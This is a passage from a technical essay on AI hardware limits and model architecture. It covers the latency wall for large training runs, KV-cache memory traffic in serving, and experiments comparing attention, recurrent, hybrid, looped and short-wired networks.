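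Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, if a multiply-add counts as two. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations in total, and each step on a batch of b tokens takes 6 × N × b. At the same batch size, a model ten times as large needs 100 times as many operations, spread over ten times as many steps. To finish in three months, its developer needs 100 times as many chips and has a tenth of the time for each step.

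Adding chips cannot remove two serial dependencies. A batch cannot start until the previous batch has updated the weights, and a layer cannot start until it has the previous layer's output.

The first consequence is lower utilisation, which is the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that a run uses. An H100 GPU can do about 299 multiply-adds on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes d³ multiply-adds but moves only 3d² numbers, so the arithmetic takes less time than the memory transfers when d is below about 896, and the chip is idle for the difference. Dividing a run among more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, which lowers utilisation once they fall below that size.

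Links between machines require even larger pieces. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a machine with eight H100s needs a block of at least 26,400 × 26,400 weights and has to process 591 tokens at a time, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic. A three-month training run reaches this minimum at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which corresponds to a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with around 15 trillion parameters. In a larger run, the chips spend more of their time waiting for data.

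Their full simulation gives the same figure for the point where utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what one GPU can sustain. For the older A100 the figure is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because Nvidia improved the H100's arithmetic speed more than its memory and links.

### The latency wall

A developer who accepts low utilisation can keep adding chips, but at some size the unavoidable delays leave too little time to finish. Epoch AI works through a run with 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, in which a matrix multiplication and the exchange after it take at least 9 microseconds. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so one step takes at least

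4 × 120 × 9 µs = 4.32 ms

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion such steps. These can process 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with 364 trillion parameters. Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion and puts the training run at about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Under these assumptions, adding more chips would not allow a larger run.

Distance contributes little to the 9 microseconds. Light travels 1.8 kilometres through fibre in that time, farther than most links in a data centre. About half of the figure comes from a measurement on a single A100, which takes 4.5 microseconds to do even a tiny matrix multiplication because of the overhead of starting it. The rest is an allowance for the network. Better engineering could therefore reduce the delay, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is perhaps the most that is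 possible without a major change in technology.

The size of the largest possible run depends on four quantities:

largest run ∝ (batch size × training time)² / (layers × delay)²

A tenfold cut in delay would thus raise the wall 100-fold, and training for six months instead of three would raise it fourfold. Utilisation also depends on bandwidth. In the simulation, cutting all delays tenfold raises the point at which utilisation falls from 2 × 10²⁸ to only 10²⁹ operations, and connecting all the GPUs at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹.

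The least certain quantity is the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but beyond some point the extra precision is hardly worth having. In the theory that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the benefit of a step is proportional to

1 / (1 + n/b)

where n measures the noise. A batch of size n gets half the greatest possible benefit, and a batch four times as large gets 80 per cent. They assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Data from DeepSeek suggest something closer to the cube root, which would move the fall in utilisation to 3 × 10³³. Another study, published a few days before theirs, would put it at 3 × 10³⁰. One poorly known exponent can therefore shift the result by five orders of magnitude.

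Some of the omissions make the estimate optimistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mostly ignore the layout of the network. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a later model of machine-learning systems, treats layout as a separate limit that depends on how much data can cross between two halves of the network, the same kind of cut Thompson used for chips. If the upper switches carry less than the machines below them can send, utilisation will fall sooner than estimated.

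### The forecast and the runs of 2026

When Epoch AI published its account in late 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations around late 2027.

Training compute has since grown roughly as expected. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures, based on Epoch AI estimates, that put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, 20 times the record set about two years earlier, in 2024. The increase was uneven, and Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth at fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations in the second half of 2028, a little later than forecast, and the latency wall around the end of 2032.

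The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In three months on a single training run, at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a quarter of the amount at which utilisation should fall. But its owner divides it among several jobs. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Elon Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters, and that it also supplies computing power to Anthropic. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations on the same assumptions.

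No known run has therefore been large enough to test the predicted fall in utilisation. The latency wall is much further away, and cost may limit developers before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. A run at the wall would be 20 times as large, and would still cost around a trillion dollars in 2032 even if computing per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, the recent rate in *Trends in AI*.

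### Does the training limit favour recurrence?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph see the most promise in larger batches and wider, shallower networks, which reduce the number of sequential steps and don't require recurrence. They point out that matrix layers also do most of the arithmetic in Mamba and in RWKV, another recurrent model, so their results should apply to those designs too. A transformer and a Mamba model with the same width, depth and batch size reach roughly the same limit.

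An older recurrent network, with a nonlinear update, would do much worse because each token must also wait for the one before it. If the 120-layer run above used such a network on texts of 4,096 tokens, the second layer could work on the first token while the first layer worked on the second token, so the chain would have about 4,215 stages instead of 120. Making the chain 35 times as long would shrink the largest possible run about 1,200-fold, to roughly 10²⁸ operations.

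The Recurrent Looped Transformer of Zhang and colleagues does not allow even this overlap, because the bottom layer needs the top layer's output for the previous token. With 120 layers, the chain would be 4,096 times as long as the transformer's, and the wall would be at about 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the number GPT-6 Astra used. These figures assume that every stage takes the full 9 microseconds. A network small enough to run on one chip would have shorter delays, and developers can shorten the chain by sending corrections back over only part of the text.

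Looping 120 layers four times also means running 480 layers in sequence. The largest model that could finish training in time would then have a quarter as many parameters, if 20 tokens per parameter is still the right ratio. A developer might accept a smaller model in exchange for the extra depth, but data movement is not a reason to loop the layers.

Parallelisable recurrence avoids the problem because its update is linear. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* adds a second condition, that the software must avoid writing the large state out to main memory at each step. A model that meets both conditions can train about as well in parallel as a transformer, which removes a disadvantage of recurrence without giving it an advantage.

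### Cannell's argument about reusing weights

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, explains the success of transformers by how data moves between a chip and its own memory. Conventional processors store data in one place and do arithmetic in another, and engineers call the resulting limit on speed the von Neumann bottleneck. A GPU reaches full speed only if it uses each weight many times after fetching it. Cannell estimates about 1,000 uses, the same order of magnitude as the matrix size of 896 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate for the H100.

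Developers therefore need a way to apply the same weight to many inputs at once, and Cannell considers three. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers, apply each weight at many places in an image, but Cannell thinks this is too restrictive for anything like the higher regions of the brain. Developers could instead run many copies of a network side by side, but each copy needs its own memory of the recent past. The third option, the transformer, applies each weight to many moments in time. The whole text is already known during training, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens.

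A single large recurrent network of the older kind cannot reuse weights this way, because it processes only one vector at each time step. The chip fetches every weight, uses it once and has to fetch it again for the next step. Cannell estimates the loss at a factor of about 1,000. In Cannell's account, the transformer gains its speed by processing all positions together, but this limits recursion, the repeated use of a computation's own results.

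An older recurrent network can reuse weights across different texts. A batch of 4 million tokens contains about 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens, so the network can process about 1,000 tokens at each time step. If a group of chips needs 591 tokens at a time, that is enough for one group but not two. The recurrent network could therefore use one group efficiently, but it couldn't spread its training over a large cluster. A transformer can divide the same batch into nearly 7,000 pieces of 591 tokens.

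Cannell's argument explains well why transformers displaced older recurrent networks, but it applies less to Mamba, which, like a transformer, can apply its weights to all the tokens of a training text at once. *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All* (Buckman and Gelada, 2024) describes an intermediate case. Removing one step from attention turns it into a recurrence that needs far fewer operations on long texts. Yet the first large language models of this kind trained more slowly than ordinary transformers, and many researchers dismissed the idea. This fits Cannell's argument, since how well the design suited the chip mattered more than how many operations it needed.

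Faster links between chips (the interconnect) can relieve the memory bottleneck, although Cannell concludes that the problem is "not really an interconnect issue per se". Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also consider an H100 SuperPOD, a system with much faster links between machines. These links allow a developer to spread each copy of the model over so many chips that its weights fit in the small, fast memory on the chips themselves, which reduces the number of tokens needed at a time from 591 to 16. Faster links would also remove much of the older recurrent network's handicap in reusing weights, though its tokens would still have to be processed one after another.

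### Memory traffic in serving

A transformer loses this advantage when it generates text one token at a time, and it has to reread its KV cache as well as its weights. Take a transformer with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, which stores its numbers in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Each token adds a key and a value in every layer:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

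That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million-token text. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 as 8 terabytes per second. Reading the cache at that speed takes 41 milliseconds per new token. Reading the 140 gigabytes of weights takes another 17.5 milliseconds.

A recurrent model has a fixed-size state in place of this cache. A Mamba-2-style model with a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide might expand this to 16,384 numbers inside each layer and keep 128 state values for each. Over 80 layers the state takes up 336 megabytes, as much as the transformer's cache for 1,024 tokens. The chip has to read the state and write it back for every token, which takes 0.08 milliseconds.

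| What the chip moves for one new token after a million | Data | Time at 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full KV cache | 328 GB | 41 ms |
| Hybrid with full attention in one layer out of four | 82 GB | 10 ms |
| Compressed cache of DeepSeek-V3's size | 70 GB | 9 ms |
| Recurrent state, read and written | 0.67 GB | 0.08 ms |
| Weights, in addition to any of these | 140 GB | 17.5 ms |

For a single user, the recurrent model would be only about 3.3 times as fast as the transformer, because both have to read the weights. The advantage grows when a developer serves many users together, because the users share the weights but not the caches. With 32 users who each have a million tokens of text, the transformer moves 10.6 terabytes to generate one new token for each user, while the recurrent model moves 0.16 terabytes, a 66-fold difference. At 2,000 tokens per user, there is almost no difference.

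The cache can matter even for texts that aren't extremely long if the model serves many users at once. Reading the cache takes as long as reading the weights at about 427,000 tokens for one user, or about 13,000 tokens each for 32 users. AI agents often work with long texts, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* names this kind of work as the most likely to run short of computing capacity.

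Nearly all of this traffic is between chips and their own memory. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so the cache and weights together need at least three chips. Each chip can compute attention over its own part of the cache and send only the result. In a model of this width, this result is about 16 kilobytes per layer, or 1.3 megabytes over all 80 layers, 250,000 times less than the cache. The links between chips matter mainly for their delay. If each layer needs two exchanges of 9 microseconds, the 80 layers add 1.4 milliseconds per token.

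The case for a fixed state is therefore much stronger in serving than in training. But the table also shows that DeepSeek's compression, which doesn't require a fixed state, reduces traffic slightly more than replacing three-quarters of the attention layers would, and a developer could combine the two. Hardware improvements also reduce the need for a fixed state. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of capacity for running AI agents, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

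A smaller state saves time only if it keeps the information the model will need. The recurrent model above has 336 megabytes to store what the transformer stores in 328 gigabytes. *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2025) identifies finding information in earlier text as the main weakness of recurrent models.

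## Training experiments that compare attention, recurrence and looping

### What a fixed-size state must forget

A state of B bits can take 2ᴮ different values, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different texts of length n. Once Vⁿ is larger than 2ᴮ, at least two texts must leave a recurrent model in the same state. The model will then continue both in the same way, so if its task is to repeat the text, it gets at least one of them wrong. It can copy every text without error only up to a length of

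n = B / log₂ V

A memory of 128 × 128 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 262,144 bits, enough to store about 15,400 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. The 336-megabyte state in the serving example above could in principle store 158 million tokens. In practice, recurrent models lose information after far fewer tokens because of how they write it to memory.

The simplest kind of linear attention stores a key k and a value v by adding their product to a matrix S, and reads the matrix with a query q:

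Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, output = Sₜᵀqₜ

If the keys are at right angles to one another, a query that equals one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. But a space of 128 dimensions can hold only 128 such keys. If the keys point in random directions instead, each answer also includes some of every other stored value. After n pairs, this error is about √(n/128) times as long as the correct value, so it is half as long after 32 pairs, equally long after 128 and four times as long after 2,048.

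Newer designs clear space in the state in two ways. A forgetting factor, as in Mamba-2, shrinks the old contents at each step. The delta rule subtracts what the state already holds under the new key before writing the new value. If a text puts a meeting at three o'clock and later changes it to five, plain linear attention returns a blend of the two times, while the delta rule can return five alone.

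Studies from 2023 and 2024 identified copying and recall as weak points of such models. In *Kimi Linear*, a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with newer update rules. Their own rule, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), combines the delta rule with a separate forgetting factor for each of 128 channels, while the earlier Gated DeltaNet has one factor per head. Each model had two layers with two heads and trained for up to 20,000 steps on three tasks: reversing a random sequence, looking up the values of several keys from earlier in the text, and tracking 64 separate stacks of items.

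KDA had the highest accuracy at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the first two tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks, even though its state was large enough. Two layers with two heads of 128 × 128 numbers hold over a million bits at 16-bit precision, about 30 times as many as 2,048 tokens need even with a large vocabulary. A better update rule can therefore recover much of the lost recall without a bigger state, although no rule can store more information than the state has bits.

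### Hybrids at matched size and data

A few attention layers avoid that limit because they keep every token. Kimi Linear repeats a pattern of three KDA layers and one full-attention layer. The attention layers store a compressed cache, as in DeepSeek-V3. To choose the ratio, the team trained 16-layer models with equal computation and measured their perplexity on new text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

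| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity | Growing cache, relative to full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.66 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.65 | 25% |
| 7 | 5.70 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 5.82 | 6.25% |

The first attention layer added to a model helps far more than later ones. A model with attention in one of its 16 layers was almost as good as a model with attention in all 16. The difference in quality between one and three KDA layers per attention layer is too small to matter, so three is the better choice because it needs a smaller cache.

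The main comparison used models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The team trained a full-attention model, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid with KDA on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
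| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat full attention in most comparisons, but it lost on three of the eight long-text scores, including LongBench v2, and after fine-tuning it also lost on two of the general and programming tests. The claim in the report's abstract that it beats full attention on all evaluated tasks by a sizeable margin is therefore too strong. Even a hybrid that only matched full attention would be attractive, though, because it is cheaper to run.

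The lead on long texts also depends on how the model handles token position. Most transformers encode the position of each token inside their attention layers, but Kimi Linear leaves this out and relies on the KDA layers to track order. When the team put the usual encoding back, the long-text average fell to 51.8, slightly below the full-attention score.

Kimi Linear is much faster than the full-attention model on long texts. With a million tokens of text and one user, it generated each token 2.2 times as fast. Its cache is also a quarter of the size, which leaves room to serve more users at once. With larger batches, *Kimi Linear* reports 1.84 milliseconds per token against 11.48 for full attention, a roughly sixfold gain. Kimi Linear read a million-token prompt in about a third of the time, but at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens the two models took about equally long to read the prompt.

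This is the best support so far for the view that the cost of moving data affects architecture. It supports replacing most but not all attention layers, and the recurrent layers that replace them have no short-wired structure. Moonshot AI later kept the pattern in Kimi K3, which vLLM (2026), a model-serving software project, describes as mostly KDA with periodic full attention.

### Running the same layers again

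Looping changes a model's depth instead of its memory. Experiments can compare a block of k layers that runs L times with two ordinary transformers. One has k layers and the same number of parameters as the looped model. The other has kL layers, so it does the same amount of arithmetic as the looped model but has L times as many parameters in its layers. If the looped model only matches the k-layer transformer, the extra passes are useless, whereas if it matches the kL-layer transformer, that transformer's extra parameters are useless.

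In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons, starting with small artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing down intermediate steps. With 32 numbers, a 12-layer model got every answer right, a one-layer model got none right, and a one-layer model looped 12 times got 99.6 per cent right. In another task, which extends what induction heads do, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the current letter, move to the letter after it and repeat this from there. With 32 such hops, one layer got 49 per cent right, six separate layers got 99.6 per cent and one layer looped six times got 99.5 per cent.

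Looping suits these tasks because the same operation solves every step. Predicting general text also requires facts, and the results for language models are more mixed. Saunshi and colleagues trained models with up to 24 layers and about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Mathematical word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
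|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

Looping closed only about a third of the gap in perplexity and a similar share of the gap on questions answered from memory. But the looped model beat the 24-layer model, which stores twice as many layers, on word problems and simple reasoning.

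The last row of the table weakens the case for looping. All 24 layers of that model have their own weights, but training rewards similarity between each group of four layers and the next. The model kept the low perplexity of an ordinary transformer and did better on reasoning than the looped model. A developer with enough memory could therefore get the reasoning benefit without looping. It remains unclear why repeated layers help reasoning.

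### How much one loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, provide the most careful comparison at equal computation. They trained 116 models in which each token passes through 20 layers. The ordinary models have 20 separate layers. The looped models have two separate layers at each end and a middle block of eight, four or two layers, which runs two, four or eight times. Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well from the same amount of training data:

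effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec is the number in the loop, and r is the number of passes. Each pass would be worth as much as a new block if φ were 1, and repeating the block would add nothing if φ were 0. The fit gave a φ of 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a block that runs four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks.

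In the paper's example, a model with 410 million parameters that loops four times predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with one billion. For the same quality, the looped model needs about 30 per cent fewer parameters and about 70 per cent more training compute.

The exponent φ depends on how the loop is built and trained. Many developers save memory by sending gradients back through only the last few passes, which lowers φ to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry several residual streams in parallel between passes, raise φ to 0.65, making a block that runs four times equivalent to about 2.5 blocks.

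Loops can also make training fail. If each pass multiplies part of the hidden state by 1.2, that part is about 18 times as large after 16 passes. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs to multipliers of this kind and designed a model of the same name that keeps them below one. It trained successfully at learning rates up to five times the highest that worked for the unmodified looped design.

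Parcae, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 2.99 points higher on a standard collection of tests than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, trained on the same data. This does not contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, because the looped model did more arithmetic. Prairie and colleagues also found that a developer who spends more on training should increase loops and data together, and that the benefit of additional loops at run time levels off.

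### Larger looped models

Huginn, the model with four looped core layers, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It can run up to 50 loops, at which point it does about as much arithmetic as a 50-billion-parameter model, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). Its scores on reasoning tests rise with the number of loops. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, calls the work a proof of concept, with only one model trained at scale. Huginn shows that a looped model of this size can work, but the matched comparison covers only the early part of its training, because its developers trained the twin without recurrence on just 180 billion tokens.

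The two Ouro models had nearly ten times as much training data, 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, a project by ByteDance and several universities. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Each runs its whole stack of layers four times. The team began with eight passes but reduced this to four after the training loss became unstable.

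The smaller Ouro scored 82.4 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 59.6 for Qwen3-4B, a transformer with almost three times as many parameters. On MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, it scored 67.4 against 73.2. Ouro needs less storage for its parameters, but its four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more arithmetic per token than one pass through 4 billion. Its training, including the early part with eight passes, took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, against 8.6 × 10²³ for Qwen3-4B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Ouro's training data was also different, with more mathematics and code in the later stages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of looping.

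Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled tests, in which looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Looping helped with tasks that require combining several facts, which agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' results. A frontier model needs broad factual knowledge as well as reasoning ability, so cutting its parameter count by a factor of L would lose knowledge unless the model can look facts up elsewhere.

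### What looping saves

The transformer in the serving example above has 80 layers, 70 billion parameters and 16-bit weights. A developer could replace it with 20 layers that run four times. Leaving aside the embeddings, the costs of generating one token for one user would be:

| Quantity | 20 layers | 20 layers, run four times | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 35 GB | 35 GB | 140 GB |
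| Multiply-adds in the matrix layers | 17.5 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Weights read if the chip refetches them each pass | 35 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Weights read if they stay on the chip between passes | 35 GB | 35 GB | 140 GB |
| Cache added | 0.08 MB | 0.33 MB | 0.33 MB |

Looping divides the stored weights by four but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. It reduces memory traffic only if the weights stay on the chip from one pass to the next. At 8 terabytes per second, reading them would then take 4.4 milliseconds per token instead of 17.5. But a single layer of this model takes up 1.75 gigabytes, and one of Groq's chips holds 0.23 gigabytes. A developer would need about 150 such chips to hold the looped model's weights, compared with about 610 for the ordinary model. Looping therefore makes it cheaper to keep all the weights on chips, but spreading them across chips creates more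 traffic between chips than using a single processor would.

Large batches already provide most of this saving. With 32 users, the chip uses each weight 32 times per fetch, and looping four times could raise that to 128. The benefit is therefore greatest on a phone or laptop, where one person uses a small model and memory is limited. In training, looping four times also cuts the gradient data exchanged between copies of a model to a quarter, but the traffic inside each copy stays about the same.

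Each pass normally stores its own keys and values, so the cache for a million-token text remains at 328 gigabytes. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) addresses this by sharing the cache between passes. A transformer without loops can also share caches between layers, so data movement favors looping only where storage is scarce or the weights fit on the chip.

### Carrying results from one token to the next

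A model can also gain depth by passing results from one token to the next. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026, Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison) tested a transformer that feeds its final hidden state for one token into the computation of the next. The model still uses attention, and its cache still grows with the text. The researchers also inserted a "thought token" after each ordinary token, an extra position where the model runs its layers once more on its own hidden state without producing a word.

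Such feedback normally prevents parallel training. Huang and colleagues instead process the whole text in parallel several times, and in each pass, every position takes its feedback from the previous position's state in the previous pass. Two passes were enough on average. This largely avoids the long serial chain that would make the Recurrent Looped Transformer slow to train.

The experiments compared mixture-of-experts models of 16 and 20 layers, with about a billion parameters. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better.

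| Model | Time per token | Parameters | 16 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.0× | 1.0× | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| Twice as many layers | 2.0× | 1.9× | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| Looped twice | 2.0× | 1.0× | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| With feedback | 1.1× | 1.0× | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| With feedback and twice as many layers | 2.2× | 2.0× | 0.780 | 0.741 |
| With feedback and one thought token | 2.3× | 1.0× | 0.783 | 0.742 |

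Feedback alone did as well as doubling the number of layers and increased the time per token by only a tenth, though it required more arithmetic in training. This seems a better choice than looping for a developer who expects to serve a model widely. Adding a thought token then achieved 83 per cent of the gain from doubling the layers in the smaller model and 95 per cent in the larger, with about 48 per cent fewer parameters.

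The models in the table were trained on the same amount of text but with different amounts of computation. When Huang and colleagues matched computation for the 16-layer design, the model with a thought token started behind the ordinary transformer of double depth, at 0.783 against 0.769. At the largest budget, it had almost caught up, at 0.718 against 0.717, after training on half as much new text, and it had overtaken the looped model, which reached 0.729. However, a model trained with up to two thought tokens got worse when it had to use three or four.

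*Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, MIT and Adobe, November 2026) gives every layer its own running state. This state passes from token to token beside the residual stream and influences what the layer attends to, what it writes to the cache and how its feed-forward part behaves. A model with 406 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, reached a perplexity of 14.40, about 6.6 per cent lower than the 15.41 of an ordinary transformer of the same size.

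Other improvements to the residual stream give a similar gain. An ordinary transformer with hyper-connections and an extra path from the input reached 14.22, better than the basic lattice model. Adding the lattice to both lowered this to 13.61, so the running states still help, but by only 4.3 per cent over a transformer that already has the other improvements. Lattice models with 22 layers also had a 45 per cent smaller cache than a 40-layer transformer, because they had fewer attention layers, each with a cache of the usual size.

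Duggal and colleagues also added the lattice to two recurrent models without attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and it lowered perplexity at every state size they tested. Gated DeltaNet with a lattice beat a plain version whose state was four times as large. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage because it doesn't count the lattice's own states, but it again suggests that how a model uses its memory matters as much as the memory's size.

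### From small runs to frontier models

The main lattice comparison used about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train each model, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 20 million times as many. Kimi Linear's matched comparison used about 2.5 × 10²² operations per model, 1/40,000 as many as GPT-6 Astra.

Schwethelm and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models over a nearly 900-fold range of computation, up to 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Throughout that range, models that loop four times had a perplexity 5 to 8 per cent higher than ordinary ones. A gap that stays the same over a wide range is better evidence than a large gap at one size. It makes a reversal from scale alone unlikely just beyond the range tested, though a better loop design could still change the result, as hyperconnections did.

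Small differences in slope are much harder to extrapolate. The Kimi team fitted these curves for loss, where C is training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations:

full attention: 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

In the tested range, the full-attention model needs about 1.16 times as much computation as the hybrid to reach the same loss. But its loss curve falls slightly faster, and the two curves would cross at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 2,000 times the largest run in the fit and far below the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. The fit is too uncertain to show which design would do better at frontier scale, because changing the last digit of one exponent by one moves the crossing by a factor of about three. The team also tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid, which may have put the hybrid at a disadvantage.

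The best design also depends on which resource is scarce. Looping works well when storage is limited, but poorly when computation is limited. Feedback between tokens becomes more attractive if developers run short of new text, because Huang and colleagues' model needed only half as much text at equal computation. Hybrids are most useful to developers who serve long texts to many people. Small experiments can identify these trade-offs, but how much each one matters depends on a developer's costs.

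Limits that follow from a design, such as the counting limit of a fixed-size state, are more likely to carry over. Looping also helped with multi-step tasks in toy models, billion-parameter models and Ouro.

Perplexity is a poor guide to how a model will respond to later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. The Kimi team applied reinforcement learning to the hybrid and the full-attention model with the same settings, and the hybrid improved faster on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro and got no significant improvement. One obstacle was that the fast software for generating answers was designed for models that use the same number of passes for every token, while Ouro can stop early on easy tokens.

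## Experiments with short-wired and cellular networks

The hybrids and looped models in the training experiments all use dense matrices, so their results don't show whether a network can work with only short wires. Some researchers have studied this by giving each artificial neuron a position in space and penalizing long connections during training. Others allow connections only between neighbours.

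### Charging a network for its wires

Ordinary training has no reason to keep related neurons close together, because a neuron's position in its layer doesn't affect the output. Brain-inspired modular training, which *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced, adds a price for distance. For the connections between hidden neurons, the quantity to minimise becomes

prediction error + λ × Σ |w| × (1 + A × d)

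where w is the strength of a connection and d its length. The factor λ sets the price of connections in general, and A sets the extra price of distance. If A is zero, the penalty removes weak connections whatever their length.

Training can weaken a long connection but can't move the neurons at either end, so the method also tries swapping the positions of two neurons, along with all their connections. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes, and the method keeps a swap if it shortens the wiring.

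*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona et al., 2023) applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 neurons on a 20 × 20 grid, trained on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The trained network relied on about 100 neurons, mostly with short connections, and neurons with similar functions were close together. Some fairly strong long connections remained, probably between clusters. For a given wiring length, the network made fewer errors than one trained with A set to zero.

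This advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons in a line, and the method only matched the plain penalty on a harder set of 84 tasks. The 20 easier tasks need very little communication, since a network can solve them even if each hidden neuron connects only to itself. In *Seeing is Believing*, the penalised network had a slightly higher test loss than one without a penalty. The institute behind Liu and colleagues' work says it is unknown whether the method scales to modern architectures.

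Achterberg and colleagues (2023) also trained recurrent networks whose units have positions in space. *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence* (Béna, 2026) cites their work as evidence that wiring limits make networks more efficient and modular, and that the resulting clusters specialise in different tasks. Béna's own experiments support only part of this claim.

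In Béna's task, a recurrent network moves through a grid one column at a time. Each cell contains an instruction for reordering five numbers and a pointer to a row in the next column. The network has to follow the pointers and apply only the instructions in the cells they lead to. It trains on grids with 10 columns and then has to handle grids with 20.

The networks have 256 recurrent neurons and a fixed number of connections, about 6 per cent of those possible in one example. When training shrinks a connection to zero, the algorithm removes it and activates another at random. Béna compared networks whose training penalises long connections more to otherwise identical networks whose training penalises every connection equally, using the best average penalty for each type.

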